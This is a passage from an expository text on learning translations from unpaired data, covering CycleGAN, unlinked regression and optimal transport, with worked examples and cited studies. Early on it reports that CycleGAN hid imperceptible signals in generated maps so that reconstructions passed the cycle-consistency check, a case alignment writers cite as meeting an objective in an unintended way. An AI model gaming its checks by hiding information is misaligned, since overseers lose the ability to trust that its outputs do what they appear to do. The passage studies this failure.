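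Adding noise to the generated maps with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 disrupted the reconstructed photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could. Ordinary JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which varied over distances of two pixels or more, had little effect. U therefore relied mostly on the faint signal and much less on the streets and blocks that a person would see.

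Chu and colleagues also took an arbitrary map and searched for a small change that would make U produce a chosen photograph of somewhere else. They found one for virtually any starting map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. A map of one district can thus encode the photograph of another, so a wrong pairing can still pass the cycle test. The required change became smaller as training went on, which indicates that U was becoming more sensitive to such signals while T learned to produce them.

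This experiment shows that being able to recover an input is poor evidence that the translation is right. It does not show that hidden signals cause wrong translations, because the maps T drew were often reasonable. Writers on AI alignment have cited it as a small, well-documented example of a system that meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Chu and colleagues proposed giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, so that T would not need to hide them in the picture.

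Hidden signals can do harm when people use the translations as training data. *Focus on Content Not Noise*, a microscopy paper, describes laboratories that use CycleGAN to generate images of cell nuclei from masks, which mark where the nuclei should be. Each mask then serves as the label for its image. The paper reports that earlier images did not always match their masks, and attributes this partly to CycleGAN hiding information for the reconstruction in the images' fine detail instead of drawing the required content.

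### Tumors that appeared and disappeared

In the cases so far, T* has been one of the mappings that match Q. If the two collections differ in composition, T* does not match Q, so any mapping that matches Q perfectly must make errors.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) demonstrated this with synthetic brain scans in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*. They trained CycleGAN to turn FLAIR images into T1 images. Half of the FLAIR images always showed tumors, but they varied the share of T1 training images with tumors from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. They then translated 300 new scans and used an 80% accurate classifier to diagnose them in place of a doctor.

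The classifier found tumors in more of the translated scans as the share of approved images with tumors increased. CycleGAN removed tumors from the scans of sick patients when none of the approved images had tumors, and added them to scans of healthy brains when all of the approved images did.

If a share p of the inputs and a share q of the approved outputs have tumors, any mapping that matches the output distribution Q must change the diagnosis for at least |p − q| of the inputs. If p = 0.5, that is at least one patient in five when q = 0.3, and every patient with a tumor when q = 0. When p = q, the minimum is zero, but if both are 0.5, a mapping that swaps healthy and sick for every patient also matches Q.

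The cycle loss doesn't prevent this, even though U has to put each missing tumor back. Cohen and colleagues point out that the translated image can encode the information U uses to reconstruct the original, as the generated maps did.

They also trained two kinds of model on matched pairs of scans. One minimized only the pixel-by-pixel difference from the true T1 image and showed the least bias. It failed on tumors when its training set contained none, but it could still translate healthy scans when every training scan had a tumor, probably because a brain with a tumor also contains healthy tissue. The other had a discriminator that received each input together with its output. Diagnoses from its translations were steadier than those from CycleGAN's, but its pixel error still changed with the share of tumors.

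The experiment deliberately exaggerates the mismatch, and the classifier also made mistakes. But a hospital would create the same kind of imbalance if it collected one kind of scan mostly from sick patients and another mostly from healthy volunteers. Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not interpret translated images directly, though they don't object to using such images to improve another model's training. *StegoGAN* (2024) still lists invented objects and hidden signals as known failures of such translators, and proposes a model that uses the hidden signals to keep invented objects out of the images.

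### The simplicity hypothesis

These failures make the successes harder to explain. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) asked why a system that learns to match handbags with shoes of a similar style does not turn striped bags into checkered shoes and checkered bags into striped ones. That swap is invertible, and the shoes would look just as real. The frequency of each pattern is unlikely to explain this, because nobody had selected the images to make stripes equally common among bags and shoes.

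Their answer is that the intended mapping is close to the least complex mapping that matches the target collection well. To measure complexity, they write a mapping as a neural network,

T = W_{n+1} ∘ σ ∘ W_n ∘ … ∘ σ ∘ W₁.

Each W is an invertible linear transformation, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a constant. The complexity C(T) is the smallest n for which such a formula exists, that is, the depth of the shallowest network that computes T. Galanti and colleagues use it as a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program for a task.

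In Galanti and colleagues' simplest example, the inputs are spread evenly over a horizontal line segment at height 0.5 and the outputs over another at height 2, both running from 0 to 1. Infinitely many mappings match the two distributions, but a network with one hidden layer of two units can represent only two of them. One moves each point straight up, from (x, 0.5) to (x, 2), and the other also reverses the segment, ending at (1 − x, 2). Galanti and colleagues regard both as meaningful, but the second is wrong for someone who needs the left end to stay on the left, and limiting the network's depth does not exclude it.

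The number of distinct mappings of minimal complexity is also provably at most the number of approximate MPAs that a network of twice the minimal depth can compute. The doubling makes sense because going forward through one mapping and backward through another reshuffles the inputs and uses the layers of both networks.

The claim that such MPAs are rare is a prediction, not part of the theorem. Galanti and colleagues argue that natural images have few near-perfect symmetries, and that exchanging small groups of images would take a very complex network. The rotated-Gaussian construction gives many smooth MPAs, but nobody has shown that shallow networks can compute them for real images. The digit experiment is evidence against the prediction, at least for data that fall into classes of similar size.

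### Testing depth and agreement

The hypothesis implies that extra depth should harm an unpaired translator, because a deeper network can represent more of the wrong solutions. Paired training avoids this problem if there is enough data. Galanti, Benaim and Wolf (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs*, tested this with DiscoGAN, a system similar to CycleGAN, by translating photographs of men's faces into women's. With fewer than six layers, the network did not produce convincing women's faces. The faces most resembled the original person with six layers and matched the target collection better with eight. With more layers, the faces still looked real but no longer corresponded to the inputs.

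Researchers measured the correspondence by comparing the content of each input and its output, using another network trained to recognize objects. The similarity fell as they added layers. This test is fair if the correct output resembles the input, as it does for faces, but it would penalize a correct translator that had to change the content.

The hypothesis also implies that a small network should do well without cycle loss. Galanti and colleagues trained CycleGAN with and without it, averaging over 20 runs. Removing the cycle loss made the results slightly worse on aerial photographs and maps and slightly better on building facades. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, saw the collapse on street photographs. These results suggest that the cycle loss can help keep the output dependent on the input, but that a suitable network can sometimes do this without it.

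Their main theorem bounds the error of a learned mapping T₁ when no pairs are available. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, and up to a constant factor, it is

D(T₁, T*) ≲ max D(T₁, T₂) + c · min ρ(T#P, Q) + K.

D is the mean squared difference between the outputs of two mappings. The first term takes the maximum over every mapping T₂ that the same training procedure might have returned, so it measures how much the possible solutions differ. In the second term, ρ measures how well a discriminator can distinguish generated outputs from genuine ones, and the minimum selects the best-matching candidate T. The tolerance c is at least 1. K is small if some candidate is close to T*, or if the slopes of a smooth discriminator align with that candidate's errors.

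A developer can estimate the first two terms without pairs, but not K, which depends on T*. Suppose a training procedure could return only the mirrored temperature rule. The first two terms would be zero, because the solutions would not disagree and the outputs would match perfectly. The mean squared error would still be 324, and K would have to account for all of it. Agreement among solutions is therefore evidence of correctness only if there is some reason to think a correct solution is among them. Galanti and colleagues found K to be small, but they needed the true pairs to measure it.

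The bound still led to a useful method, which trains one network normally and a second to match the target collection while differing from the first as much as possible. If the two networks still end up similar, the first one's solution is probably close to the only one available. On five datasets and with three translation systems, the resulting error estimate followed the true error during training better than the ordinary losses did. All five tasks, such as turning photographs of shoes into outlines, keep the layout of the input, so the method has been shown to work only where the intended mapping is simple.

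### Short moves from a quiet start

Depth cannot distinguish the correct temperature rule from its mirror image, because both are straight lines, but the distance that a mapping moves its inputs can. De Bézenac, Ayed and Gallinari (2019), in *Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation*, found that CycleGAN tends to find mappings with a low transport cost, such as the average squared distance between an input and its output. If the temperatures are treated as plain numbers, this cost is 2,320 for the correct rule and 2,500 for the mirrored one.

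CycleGAN's networks consist largely of residual layers, which add a correction to their input:

x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k(x_k).

If the initial weights are close to zero, the corrections v_k are too, and each layer begins by copying its input. Training then moves the points until they match the target collection, after which the adversarial loss does not reward moving them further. The resulting mapping therefore tends to move points only short distances, even though the loss does not require this.

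De Bézenac and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the scale of the initial weights. On a simple task with known pairs, CycleGAN recovered the right pairing at a scale of 0.01 but lost it at a scale of 1, where the results also varied more across five runs and the transport cost was higher. When they added this cost to the objective, the network found the right pairs even with large initial weights.

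They also tracked a bell curve through the layers of a network learning to turn it into another bell curve. With small initial weights, the intermediate distributions stayed close to the shortest path between the two. When the initial weights had a scale of 1.5, the distributions moved chaotically and the network lost the pairing. The adversarial and cycle losses stayed the same throughout these experiments, so the starting weights alone determined whether the translator paired the points correctly.

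Mapping each input to a nearby output gives the right pairs for some tasks and the wrong pairs for others. De Bézenac and colleagues found that CycleGAN paired points correctly when the target was a shifted copy of the input. When they also rotated the copy, CycleGAN still moved points only short distances and got the pairs wrong. Zhu and colleagues had earlier tried to turn dogs into cats, which requires a change of shape, but their system made only minimal changes to the dogs. They suspected that the network's design was responsible.

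### One pair of collections, two intended mappings

De Bézenac and colleagues then built a test that uses the same two collections of images for two different tasks. Images in the first collection show either a 0 on the left or a 1 on the right. In the second, the 0s are on the right and the 1s on the left. Task 1 is to change the digit and keep its position, so that a 0 on the left becomes a 1 on the left. Task 2 is to keep the digit and move it to the other side. Both mappings are invertible, and both produce images that match the second collection.

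| System | Success on Task 1 | Success on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 99.9% | 0% |
| Lowest transport cost, standard distance | 99.9% | 0% |
| Lowest transport cost, position ignored | 15.4% | 83.4% |

CycleGAN produced the same solution every time. Testing it only on Task 1 would suggest that it preserves meaning almost perfectly, while testing it only on Task 2 would suggest that it never does. Its bias toward small changes happened to suit the purpose of Task 1 but not that of Task 2. For the network, redrawing a digit in place was a smaller change than moving it across the image, although a person might well call the move simpler.

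To solve Task 2, de Bézenac and colleagues had to supply information about the task's purpose. They trained a classifier to tell whether a digit was on the left or the right, then removed the internal features it relied on from the transport cost. Moving a digit then added little to that cost, while changing the digit still added a lot. Training the classifier required the digit's position in each training image, but no matched pairs.

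The limit also applies to newer translators, including those that use diffusion or flow models instead of a discriminator. No translation can satisfy both tasks, because a 0 on the left cannot become both a 1 on the left and a 0 on the right. A method that learns only from the two collections receives the same data for both tasks, so its average success rates on them cannot add up to more than 100%. A better image generator can make the digits sharper without raising that total.

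## Can knowing an order replace knowing the pairs?

Numbers, unlike photographs, have a natural order. If a learner has to predict one number from another and knows that larger inputs go with larger outputs, it can recover the intended mapping from two unmatched lists. Statisticians call this task unlinked or uncoupled regression. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) traces the wider problem to DeGroot and Goel's 1980 work on a "broken sample", in which an unknown permutation has scrambled the pairs.

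Carpentier and Schlüter (2016), in *Learning relationships between data obtained independently*, studied how much people with different incomes pay for their homes. The UK's Land Registry records sale prices but nothing about the buyers, and wage surveys contain little about homes, so nobody can match the two sources person by person. But we can reasonably assume that richer people pay more on average.

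### Matching percentiles

Let F_P(x) be the fraction of inputs at or below x, and F_Q(y) the fraction of outputs at or below y. These are the cumulative distribution functions of P and Q. An increasing mapping T that sends P to Q must satisfy a simple formula:

1. Because T is increasing, T(X) is at or below T(x) exactly when X is at or below x.
2. The probability that X is at or below x is F_P(x). Since T sends P to Q, the probability that T(X) is at or below T(x) is F_Q(T(x)).
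3. These probabilities are equal, so F_Q(T(x)) = F_P(x), and therefore T(x) = F_Q⁻¹(F_P(x)).

In other words, the person at the 60th percentile of income buys the house at the 60th percentile of price. *Unlinked Monotone Regression* (Balabdaoui, Doss and Durot, 2021) proves that the solution is unique even if the mapping is flat in places, provided the inputs have a continuous distribution. For the temperature readings, the formula gives 1.8x + 32, which is the correct rule.

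Five incomes and five house prices can be paired in 5! = 120 ways, but only one pairing is increasing. In thousands of pounds, an income of 40 is the third-lowest of the five, so F_P(40) = 3/5, and the increasing pairing matches it with the third-lowest price, 240.

| Income | Price if increasing | Price if decreasing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 150 | 500 |
| 30 | 180 | 300 |
| 40 | 240 | 240 |
| 60 | 300 | 180 |
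| 100 | 500 | 150 |

The decreasing rule uses the same five prices in reverse order and, like the mirrored temperature rule, fits the data equally well. For continuous distributions, it is T(x) = F_Q⁻¹(1 − F_P(x)). *Partial Identification of Policy-Relevant Treatment Effects with Instrumental Variables via Optimal Transport* (2026) explains that, among all couplings, the increasing rule gives the highest average product of input and output and the decreasing rule gives the lowest. In the example, the correlation between income and price is 0.996 under the increasing rule and −0.80 under the decreasing one. The lists therefore do not show even whether richer people pay more or less, and the direction has to come from outside the data.

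The direction matters just as much for an assistant that should refuse the most dangerous 20% of requests. Suppose its developers can score requests by danger and assume that a more dangerous request never gets a more helpful response. Then the only deterministic rule with a 20% refusal rate is to refuse the most dangerous fifth. If the direction is reversed, the assistant refuses the safest fifth, and its refusal rate is still 20%.

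### Why sorting fails when there is noise

Real house prices do not depend on income alone. Suppose the lowest earner in the table inherits money and buys a house for 600 instead of 150. The sorted prices are now 180, 240, 300, 500 and 600, so sorting assigns the wrong price to all five people.

The usual model is y = T*(x) + ξ, where T*(x) is the average output for input x and ξ is random noise with mean zero. Noise makes the outputs more spread out than the averages, and matching by sorted order includes this extra spread in the estimated relationship. For example, if x is a standard Gaussian, T*(x) = 2x, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, the outputs have variance 4 + 1 = 5. As the data grows, the slope from matching percentiles approaches √5, or about 2.24, instead of 2.

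With pairs, a learner can average the prices that people with similar incomes paid, and the noise largely cancels out. Without pairs, it has to remove the noise from the distribution of outputs as a whole, which is called deconvolution. Carpentier and Schlüter's method does this in three steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of incomes.
2. Use the distribution of prices and the known distribution of the noise to estimate how T*(x) is distributed.
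3. Match the percentiles of the two estimates.

In the Gaussian example, subtracting the noise variance of 1 from 5 leaves 4, which gives the correct slope of 2.

This works only if the learner knows the noise distribution. Balabdaoui and colleagues point out that a slope of 1 with a noise variance of 4 produces exactly the same input and output distributions as a slope of 0 with a noise variance of 5, which would mean that the input has no effect. The learner cannot distinguish these cases even with unlimited data, so the method needs the assumption about noise as much as the assumption about order.

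Sometimes other data can supply the noise distribution, such as a small set of true pairs or repeated measurements of each output. Balabdaoui and colleagues tried repeated measurements on a US survey of income and food spending, ignoring the pairing for 2,164 households and estimating the noise from how much each household's spending changed between two quarters. Their curve was somewhat accurate but differed noticeably from the one fitted to the true pairs. The standard deviation of the estimated noise was 266 dollars, while that of the deviations from the paired curve was 743 dollars. Much of this gap is probably because a household that always spends a lot on food shows little change between quarters.

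### How much data the missing pairs cost

*Uncoupled isotonic regression via minimum Wasserstein deconvolution* (Rigollet and Weed, 2018) works out how fast the error can shrink when the noise distribution is known. Among increasing functions with a known bound, its method picks the one whose outputs, after adding the noise, best match the observed distribution. The method relies on the fact that the distance between two increasing functions, averaged over the inputs, equals the distance between their output distributions, so an increasing function with the correct noise-free output distribution also gives the correct output for every input.

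Removing the noise is what makes the problem hard. With n observations and no pairs, the worst-case error is of order

log log n / log n,

compared with n^(−1/3) when the pairs are known. No method can improve on the unpaired rate when the noise is Gaussian. Rigollet and Weed prove this with two output distributions that have the same mean, the same variance and the same higher moments up to order k − 1, but still differ by an amount proportional to 1/k. Gaussian noise blurs them so thoroughly that n observations cannot tell them apart if k is about log n / log log n. The learner may therefore choose the wrong one, with an error of order 1/k.

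The table converts the two rates into sample sizes, with every constant set to 1.

| Target error | Observations with pairs | Observations without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 125 | 330,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 0.05 | 8,000 | 1.2 × 10³⁹ |

The theorems do not specify the constants, and the unpaired figures are extremely sensitive to them, so these figures are not forecasts. If the constant in the unpaired rate were one half, reaching an error of 0.1 would take 330,000 observations instead of 3.4 × 10¹⁵. The growth pattern is more reliable. To halve the error, a learner with pairs needs eight times as many observations, while a learner without them needs more than the square of the original number of observations.

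Simulations by Balabdaoui and colleagues show a smaller gap at modest accuracy. They compared their unpaired method, which used the true noise distribution, with ordinary increasing regression on the pairs. The table gives mean squared errors over 1,000 runs. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

| True relationship and noise | No pairs, n = 100 | Pairs, n = 100 | No pairs, n = 1,000 | Pairs, n = 1,000 |
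|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, Laplace | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Straight line, Gaussian | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Single jump, Gaussian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

For the straight line, 1,000 unpaired observations gave a larger error than 100 pairs when the noise was Gaussian, but a smaller error when it was Laplace. In theory, the method's error is guaranteed to shrink at least as fast as n^(−1/2) if the noise can take only finitely many values, and at least as fast as n^(−1/10) if it is Laplace. The guarantee for Gaussian noise is only (log n)^(−1/4).

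Very small noise can make the unpaired problem manageable, even though extra data reduce the error slowly. Durot and Mukherjee (2024), in *Minimax Optimal rates of convergence in the shuffled regression, unlinked regression*, let the noise shrink as the sample size n grows. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the smallest achievable worst-case error without pairs is of order σ/√(log n), until it reaches a floor of order n^(−1/2).

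They also asked whether it helps to know that both lists describe the same people. Without noise it helps a great deal, because sorting both lists recovers every pair exactly, whereas lists from different people still leave sampling error. But once the noise level σ exceeds roughly n^(−1/2), which is 0.01 for 10,000 people, the two problems appear to be about equally hard. The proof for Gaussian noise depends on a conjecture supported only by simulations.

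### Several features, or a few pairs

Sorting also requires a single input feature. With several features, a learner might assume a linear formula instead, but the mapping can still be undetermined. *Identifiability in Unlinked Linear Regression* (Balabdaoui, Slawski and Steffani, 2025) reviews when this happens. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, 3x₁ + 4x₂ has the same distribution as 5x₁, so the outputs do not show whether x₂ matters. If the features are independent and share a non-Gaussian distribution with finite moments of every order, the data determine the coefficients except for their order and signs. Optimal transport provides an analogue of an increasing function in many dimensions.

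A few true pairs can make unmatched lists more useful. In *Unmatched data augmentation for classification with Linkit regression*, Balabdaoui and Chen (2026) model yes-or-no outputs. For an input x, the probability of a yes is H(β·x), where H is a known increasing function and β is a list of unknown coefficients. A small matched sample gives direct evidence about β. The unmatched lists add the single condition that the average of H(β·x) over the inputs should equal the share of yes outputs.

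With enough data, adding this condition never makes the estimate less precise, provided that the same β applies to both samples. In a test on a data set of dry beans, adding it improved the classification of new examples. But one condition cannot determine several coefficients, and sometimes it adds nothing. For example, if the features are symmetric around zero and H is the standard logistic curve, the average is one half for every β.

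### Learning from comparisons between inputs

*Uncoupled Regression from Pairwise Comparison Data* (Xu, Honda and colleagues, 2019) replaces the assumption of an increasing mapping with data about order. For example, people may be unwilling to reveal their salaries but willing to say which of two colleagues earns more. The learner receives a set of inputs, the distribution of the targets (the numbers to predict), and pairs of inputs labeled with which has the larger target. Preference training for language models instead compares two responses to the same prompt.

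One could use the comparisons to rank the inputs and then match percentiles, but noise would cause the same errors as before, even with a perfect ranking. Xu and colleagues instead estimate the prediction error directly. For a model h, the mean squared error is

E[(Y − h(X))²] = E[Y²] + E[h(X)²] − 2E[Y·h(X)].

The distribution of targets gives E[Y²], and the inputs alone give E[h(X)²]. Only E[Y·h(X)] requires pairs, and this is where the comparisons help. Write X⁺ for the input with the larger target in a random comparison, and X⁻ for the other. Then

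E[h(X⁺)] = 2E[F_Q(Y)·h(X)] and E[h(X⁻)] = 2E[(1 − F_Q(Y))·h(X)].

These formulas hold because someone with salary y earns more than a randomly chosen person with probability F_Q(y). A person at the 90th percentile therefore appears among the winners 1.8 times as often as in the population, and a person at the 10th percentile 0.2 times as often.

If the targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F_Q(Y) is simply Y. The missing term E[Y·h(X)] is then half of E[h(X⁺)], which the learner can estimate by averaging the model's predictions for the winners. If the targets are spread evenly between a and b, the term is

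E[Y·h(X)] = (b/2)·E[h(X⁺)] + (a/2)·E[h(X⁻)].

The learner can now estimate the whole error without knowing the target for any input. With n_U inputs and n_R comparisons, the learned model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best model in its class by order 1/√n_U + 1/√n_R. This is the usual parametric rate, so quadrupling both n_U and n_R halves the excess. The result applies to model classes of limited complexity, whereas Rigollet and Weed allow every bounded increasing function, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

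Evenly spread targets are less unusual than they sound, because percentiles are evenly spread by definition. For example, a bank might want to know where an applicant's credit score ranks in the population.

### When ranks do not determine averages

For other targets, Xu and colleagues choose weights w₁ and w₂ for the winners and losers that make the approximation as close as possible. The remaining error is proportional to

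E|Y − 2w₁F_Q(Y) − 2w₂(1 − F_Q(Y))|,

which measures how far the target is from a straight-line function of its own percentile. More comparisons do not reduce this error.

No other method can always remove it either. Xu and colleagues prove this with two situations that produce identical data but have different correct answers. In both, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The targets fall in a low band (0 to 1), a middle band (1 to 2), or a high band (3 to 4), and are spread evenly within each band.

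| Situation | Inputs | Low | Middle | High | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
| B | negative | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1.75 |
| B | positive | 5/12 | 1/6 | 5/12 | 1.92 |

In both situations, each band contains a third of the targets overall. The comparisons are also the same, because a negative input's target is higher than a positive input's exactly half the time. But the right prediction is 1.83 for every input in situation A, while in situation B it depends on the input's sign. Comparisons depend only on ranks, but the right prediction is an average, which also depends on the gap between the middle and high bands. If the task were to predict percentiles, the right answer would be the 50th for every input in both situations.

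Xu and colleagues also tested a second method, which learns to predict percentiles and converts them back into targets. It is not exact in general, since the average percentile does not usually correspond to the average target, but its guarantee improves as the noise gets smaller. They compared both methods with ordinary linear regression on nine standard data sets, using 5,000 comparisons each. Four of the results, as mean squared errors, were these:

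| Data set | True pairs | Ranking, then percentiles | Approximated error | Predicted percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 24.5 | 110.3 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| Concrete | 109.5 | 322.9 | 111.7 | 139.1 |
| Power plant | 20.6 | 372.2 | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| Abalone | 5.05 | 20.9 | 5.26 | 5.54 |

Both methods came close to regression on the true pairs, so the impossibility result mattered little on these data. The test was favorable, however. All the models were linear, and the experimenters generated the comparisons from the true targets, so the comparisons contained no human errors. The housing data also had only 404 entries, so each appeared in about 25 comparisons on average. Swapping the target values of two entries could change many of those comparisons but would leave the list of target values the same. The comparisons therefore contain a lot of information about the pairing, and that information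 has to come from someone who knows which of two entries has the larger value.

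## Does choosing the cheapest mapping pick out the intended one?

Sorting needs a single feature with a natural order. For inputs with many features, such as the activity of thousands of genes in a cell, distance usually replaces order. Optimal transport assigns a cost to sending each input to each output, then looks for the mapping that turns P into Q at the lowest average cost. Under fairly general conditions there is exactly one such mapping, but it need not be the intended one. Cell biology is a rare field where this can be checked, because biologists can sometimes find out which cells really belong together.

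### Monge, Kantorovich and Brenier

Monge posed the original problem in 1781. With squared distance as the transport cost, the task is to find the mapping T that minimizes

E_P‖T(x) − x‖², subject to T#P = Q.

Sometimes no mapping satisfies the constraint, so in 1942 Kantorovich searched over couplings instead, minimizing

E_π‖x − y‖², over all couplings π of P and Q.

This problem always has a solution. For finite collections, the cost and the constraints are weighted sums of entries in the coupling table, so standard linear programming can solve it.

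Brenier connected the two problems in 1991. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* gives the conditions: P must have a density, which rules out distributions concentrated on separate points or on a thin surface, and inputs and outputs must have a finite average squared size. Then three things hold:

1. One mapping, T₀, has the lowest cost, and any other mapping with that cost agrees with it except on a set of probability zero.
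2. T₀ is the gradient of a convex (bowl-shaped) function φ, so T₀ = ∇φ.
3. No random coupling does better than T₀.

Without the density condition, there may be more than one cheapest mapping. For example, if the inputs are two opposite corners of a square and the outputs are the other two corners, every input is equally far from both outputs, so both pairings cost the same.

In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so T₀ is the percentile formula for increasing mappings. In several dimensions, the corresponding property is

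(T₀(x) − T₀(x′)) · (x − x′) ≥ 0,

which means that the step between two outputs never makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the step between their inputs. For a linear mapping T(x) = Ax, being the gradient of a convex function requires the matrix A to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues. Shifting a cloud of points or enlarging it meets Brenier's condition, but rotating it does not. That fits the failure of CycleGAN, with its bias toward short moves, on a rotated copy of its inputs.

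Optimal transport is more likely to recover the intended mapping between small finite sets. *Geometric Domain Adaptation via Optimal Transport for Linear Regression in R^2* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, transport between two equally large finite sets in the plane recovers shifts, scalings and rotations exactly. Whether it recovers a rotation depends on the angle. Suppose twelve points sit 30 degrees apart on a circle. After a turn of 10 degrees, each point is closest to its own rotated copy, and transport matches all twelve correctly. After a turn of 20 degrees, each point is closest to its neighbor's copy, and transport gets all twelve wrong. The turn must be smaller than half the gap between points, and this limit shrinks to zero as more points are added around the circle.

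### Uniqueness depends on the cost

Brenier also showed that, if P and Q both have densities, every mapping T that sends P to Q has the form T(x) = T₀(m(x)), where T₀ is the cheapest mapping and m leaves P unchanged. The reshuffling result for invertible mappings has the same form, with the intended mapping T* in place of T₀. Since T* also sends P to Q, T*(x) = T₀(m(x)) for some m. The cheapest mapping is therefore the intended one only if this m leaves every point where it is, and P and Q provide no evidence about whether it does.

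In several dimensions, different costs can have different cheapest mappings. *Differentiable Cost-Parameterized Monge Map Estimators* (Howard, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the theorem that gives a unique cheapest mapping for any cost h(x − y) with h strictly convex, provided that P has a density on a bounded region. In one dimension, all of these costs give the same increasing mapping.

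Every intended mapping is the cheapest one under some cost. The cost ‖T*(x) − y‖², for example, is zero when each input goes to its intended output and positive otherwise, but writing it down requires already knowing T*. The same problem arises with the three-request assistant, because there is no natural distance between a question about France and a refusal. Someone would have to fill in a table of costs, and a table that makes T* the cheapest assignment already contains the pairing.

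### A wrong match that costs less

For cells, distance has a more plausible meaning. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures how active each gene is in a cell, but it destroys the cell. A biologist who samples a tissue on Monday and again on Wednesday therefore gets two unmatched collections of cells. P is the distribution of early cells, Q is the distribution of later ones, and T* maps each early cell to what it becomes. The standard assumption is that gene activity changes as little as possible, a form of the "least action" principle from physics.

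*Cellbridge* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case where this assumption fails. Three equally large clusters of cells start in a row at height 2 and later sit at height −2. The left and right clusters swap sides on the way down.

| Cluster | Start | True destination | Squared distance | Cheapest destination | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (−2, 2) | (2, −2) | 32 | (−2, −2) | 16 |
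| Middle | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 16 | (0, −2) | 16 |
| Right | (2, 2) | (−2, −2) | 32 | (2, −2) | 16 |

The true matching has an average cost of 80/3, or about 26.7, while moving every cluster straight down costs 16. Minimizing the transport cost therefore gives the wrong matching and sends two thirds of the cells to the wrong place. With N cells in each cluster, random sampling changes the cost of the wrong matching by an amount of order N^(−1/2), so adding cells makes this error more certain.

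Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues' remedy adds information about how cells communicate. One cell releases a signaling molecule, and another carries the receptor that detects it. In the example, the middle cluster signals to the left cluster through one channel and to the right cluster through another, and these relations persist as the clusters move. The new objective is

(1 − α) · (distance cost) + α · (structure cost),

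where α sets the weight and the structure cost measures how much the matching changes the signals between pairs of cells (a version of the Gromov–Wasserstein distance).

The true matching has a structure cost of zero. The wrong one changes the signals for two of the nine ordered pairs of clusters, with a squared difference of 2 each, so its structure cost is 4/9. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues then rescale both terms so that, compared with the true matching, the wrong one has a distance term lower by exactly 1 and a structure term higher by exactly 1. The true matching therefore has the lower total cost when α, the weight on structure, is above 1/2. In simulations, a weight of about 0.7 worked well.

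This works because the two channels differ. If the middle cluster sent the same signal in both directions, swapping left and right would preserve all the relations, as a reflection does on a symmetric color wheel. Even with different channels, the structure cost depends only on which clusters match. At α = 1, any rearrangement of cells within a cluster is equally good, so the distance term is still needed to determine the individual pairs.

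On real cells, the improvement was small. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues hid the middle of three snapshots, matched the outer two, and compared the predicted middle distribution with the observed one. On all six datasets, giving some weight to structure worked best. When they used the matching to train a model of continuous motion, the error for immune cells responding to a stimulus fell from 3.70 to 3.64 at full weight. For lung tumor cells, the error was 1.99 with no structure term or with half weight, but 2.06 at full weight. On embryo snapshots taken six days apart, the structure term did not help, presumably because the signals had changed too much.

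Testing against a hidden snapshot can expose some wrong matchings, but it compares only distributions, so it cannot check individual pairs. In the three-cluster example, it would expose the wrong matching if cells moved in straight lines, because all three true paths would cross at (0, 0) halfway down.

### Learning the cost from a few known pairs

Peyré describes learning the cost as the inverse of the usual problem, since it starts from known matches and looks for a cost that explains them. Howard and colleagues built a method for cases where only a few matches are known. Their cost has the form h(Φ(x) − Φ(y)), where h is a strictly convex function and Φ is an invertible transformation, both of them neural networks. Training repeats three steps:

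1. Solve the transport problem between all the early and all the later cells under the current cost.
2. Turn the solution into a mapping and measure how far it sends the known cells from their true partners.
3. Adjust the cost to reduce this error.

Howard and colleagues tested their method on data from Live-seq, a technique that extracts a little fluid from a cell without killing it, so that biologists can measure the same cell twice. The data included 121 cells from before a change of cell type and 72 from after it, with nine known pairs. These pairs appeared inconsistent with transport based on squared distance. They compared their method with two others, which adjusted the cost to improve the coupling table and derived a mapping afterward. Lower values are better in every column.

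| What training adjusted | Form of cost | Probability on wrong partners | Error on known pairs | Mismatch with later distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping | h(Φ(x) − Φ(y)) | 0.095 | 2.02 | 7.73 |
| Coupling table | h(Φ(x) − Φ(y)) | 0.153 | 16.9 | 4.94 |
| Coupling table | unrestricted network | 0.051 | 6.91 | 19.8 |

The mapping that best matched the later distribution, Q, was the worst at predicting the known pairs, so choosing the method that best reproduced Q would have meant choosing the wrong one.

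The low error of 2.02 is weak evidence that the learned cost is right, because Howard and colleagues measured the error on the same nine pairs they used for training. They had too few pairs to hold any back for testing. They had reduced each cell to ten numbers, and in ten dimensions even a linear formula with a constant term can usually fit any nine pairs exactly. The error also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 2.21. On synthetic data, however, the method predicted new pairs better than the alternatives did. Howard and colleagues also note that known pairs never determine the cost uniquely, so they restrict its form, which adds an assumption about which mappings are plausible.

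### What family trees reveal about the match

Lineage tracing provides more evidence about the true pairs. Biologists insert DNA barcodes that a cell passes on to its descendants, or that accumulate mutations, and use them to work out which cells are related. In the worm *C. elegans*, every individual follows the same sequence of cell divisions, so biologists already know the whole family tree.

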